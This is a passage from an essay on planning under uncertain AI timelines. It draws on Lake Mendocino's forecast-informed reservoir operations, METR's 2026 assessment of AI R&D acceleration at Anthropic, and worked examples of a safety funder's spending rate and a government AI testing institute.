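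If the forecaster charges 0.4, the organization would still gain 0.18 by buying both, but it would turn down either one on its own. A manager who compares the next dollar of forecasting with the next dollar of preparation should therefore also consider buying them together.

### Lake Mendocino

Reservoir managers at Lake Mendocino, in northern California, have combined adaptive capacity with forecasts. The lake has to store water for the dry season and leave room for winter floods. Its operators follow a manual, originally from the 1950s, that sets a target level for each date based on past weather. In winter the target is 68,400 acre-feet, although the lake can hold 116,500 before water reaches the spillway. Under the manual, operators may have to release water from one storm even when no other storm is coming.

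*Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee, 2021) describes an alternative in which operators can keep some of the extra water when forecasters see no major storm coming and release water beforehand when they do. Almost all of the area's floods and water supply come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of very moist air, so researchers could concentrate on predicting one kind of storm. The committee compared four versions on 16 measures and chose one that operators could run with their existing tools.

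The US Army Corps of Engineers tried the approach in the 2019 and 2020 water years. In 2020, precipitation was only 38% of average, but the lake held nearly 20% more water than it would have under the old rules, according to a simulation. The extra water was roughly what 22,000 households use. These figures come from the agencies that ran the trial, and such a dry year can't have put much strain on flood protection.

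The dam's operators could already raise and lower the lake, but they were not allowed to do so based on a forecast. PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* credits a change in U.S. Army Corps of Engineers policy with making this possible. The Corps has also proposed a new manual that would let operators use part of the flood space according to five-day streamflow forecasts.

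Five-day forecasts gave operators enough time to decide whether to release water, and forecasters could find out within a week whether they had been right. Operators who kept too much water could usually release it before the next storm. Climate forecasts for 2050 had to guide decisions about dams and pipelines that would last for decades, and in places like Mombasa some models projected more rain and others less.

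The approach still depends on good forecasts. Ralph, James and colleagues (2025) assess it at two other California reservoirs, where operators would make room for a storm by releasing water ahead of it. They note that this requires confidence and skill. If the storm misses, the operators have given up water that people may need in summer.

The committee at Lake Mendocino would give operators more discretion once forecasts have measurably improved. AI funders could similarly give a group's forecasts more influence over their budgets as the group builds a track record.

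### Measuring how fast AI is improving

The closest thing AI planners have to a five-day forecast is a measurement of how fast AI is improving now. They can't get an arrival date from it, but they need the current doubling time to decide where to set a trigger.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval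 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders would have struggled to measure this. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- or fourfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

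Public models' benchmark scores were also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could have reflected steady progress apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, but the scores of unreleased models ruled that out. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are also missing. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted version. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing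 it might not have resolved the disagreement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, but a government can demand the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, but legislators could also require developers to confidentially give a testing institute the full version of any such assessment.

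Even with the redactions, this was much better evidence than METR had before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. With access to internal data, METR could conclude by November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

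Measuring present speed can also change forecasts of arrival dates, but it doesn't make them precise. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate and other recent data in several models of when AI could replace a company's entire research staff. The models' median dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Cotra estimated how much AI must speed up researchers' work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. She assumed that researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally to that improvement, so the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brought her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about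 12 times, but METR's doubts about surveys apply to that figure too.

It is harder to infer what happens after AI has automated AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation is closer than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until AI becomes superintelligent. A twofold speedup counts against the view that extra research work barely helps without more computing power, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace.

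Measurement may also get worse just as it becomes more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so well on them that further progress hardly shows. Developing harder tests and paying evaluators to work inside the companies would help, and both seem likely to be better uses of money than another survey about the date of AGI.

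### Models that people can update quickly

Greenblatt has argued that moderate differences in AGI timelines, such as a median 15 years away instead of six, don't matter much for deciding what to do. He makes an exception for very short timelines. If the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%, he thinks people may need a substantially different strategy.

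Greenblatt's two examples are more similar than they look. If the yearly chance is constant, moving the median from 15 years to six raises the chance within three years from 13% to 29%. A planner who ignored the shift in the median could miss over half of the increase that Greenblatt considers important. She would do better to track the three-year chance directly and pay less attention to the median.

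A reply to his post argued that timeline research is mainly valuable for building models that people can update quickly when new facts come in. Without a model, they have to work out what a finding means after it arrives, and they may not know beforehand which facts to track. Sharing a model also helps people see which inputs they disagree about.

An existing forecasting model lets researchers revise their forecasts quickly, but it can still be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published revised forecasts five days after METR's report because they already had a model to put its estimate into. They warned that they had worked fast and might have made errors, and they couldn't firmly explain why the old version had given such a low probability to what METR found.

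### Two decisions

A funder with $500 million is deciding how much to spend each year on AI safety, and a government is deciding whether to staff a testing institute like Britain's, at about £60 million a year. The table applies the six tests to both decisions.

| Test | Funder's spending rate | Government's testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs near the point where the plan changes | Yes, if she is unsure about the next five years | No, it is useful on almost any timeline |
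| Lead time longer than the warning | Partly, since she can move money quickly but grantees need time to grow | Yes, it takes up to two years to build |
| Large commitment, hard to undo | Yes, she can't recover what she spends | No, ministers can cut the budget |
| Costly to keep options open | Mainly if AI comes soon, since invested money otherwise grows | No, the yearly cost is small for a government |
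| Skill at the needed horizon | Some for the next year, little for a date | Some, for choosing the next tests |
| Someone able and willing to act | Yes, she controls the budget | Yes, if ministers will fund it and use its results |

Suppose the funder spends 5% a year. The best spending rates in Cook and Corlouer's model ranged from about 10% a year for late timelines to 30% for early ones. The model covered the whole field and used inputs from 2022, so these rates are only illustrations for her. Still, 5% is below the whole range, so she can raise her spending to 10% without another forecast.

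Deciding whether to go further is harder. At 10% she would spend $50 million a year, and at 30%, $150 million. The better choice depends mostly on whether AI arrives within about five years, which informed people like Ord and Greenblatt disagree about. Resolving that disagreement could be worth millions of dollars to her, but nobody can give her an answer she could trust.

As a more modest option, she might start at 15%, help pay for measurements of AI progress, and decide now to spend more if, in six months, several companies are still progressing at twice their old rate. She should also pay some grantees to prepare to expand, perhaps by training managers and lining up projects. Otherwise she may get the warning and have nowhere useful to put the money.

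The government doesn't need a timeline forecast before it sets up the institute. If a serious AI accident would cost £10 billion, the institute would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by 0.6 percentage points. Officials whose AGI forecasts differ by 20 years could all think that reduction likely, because the institute would also test models that companies are releasing now. The long lead time is a reason to start hiring, since spending a year studying timelines first would delay the institute by a year.

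Once the institute exists, its staff will need narrower forecasts of which abilities models will gain over the next six months, so that they can write the right tests. They will soon learn whether those forecasts were accurate. A larger forecasting effort would make sense if ministers wanted to add a £2 billion secure computing center. Before signing a contract they couldn't easily cancel, they would need to estimate how much computing the tests would require over the next few years.
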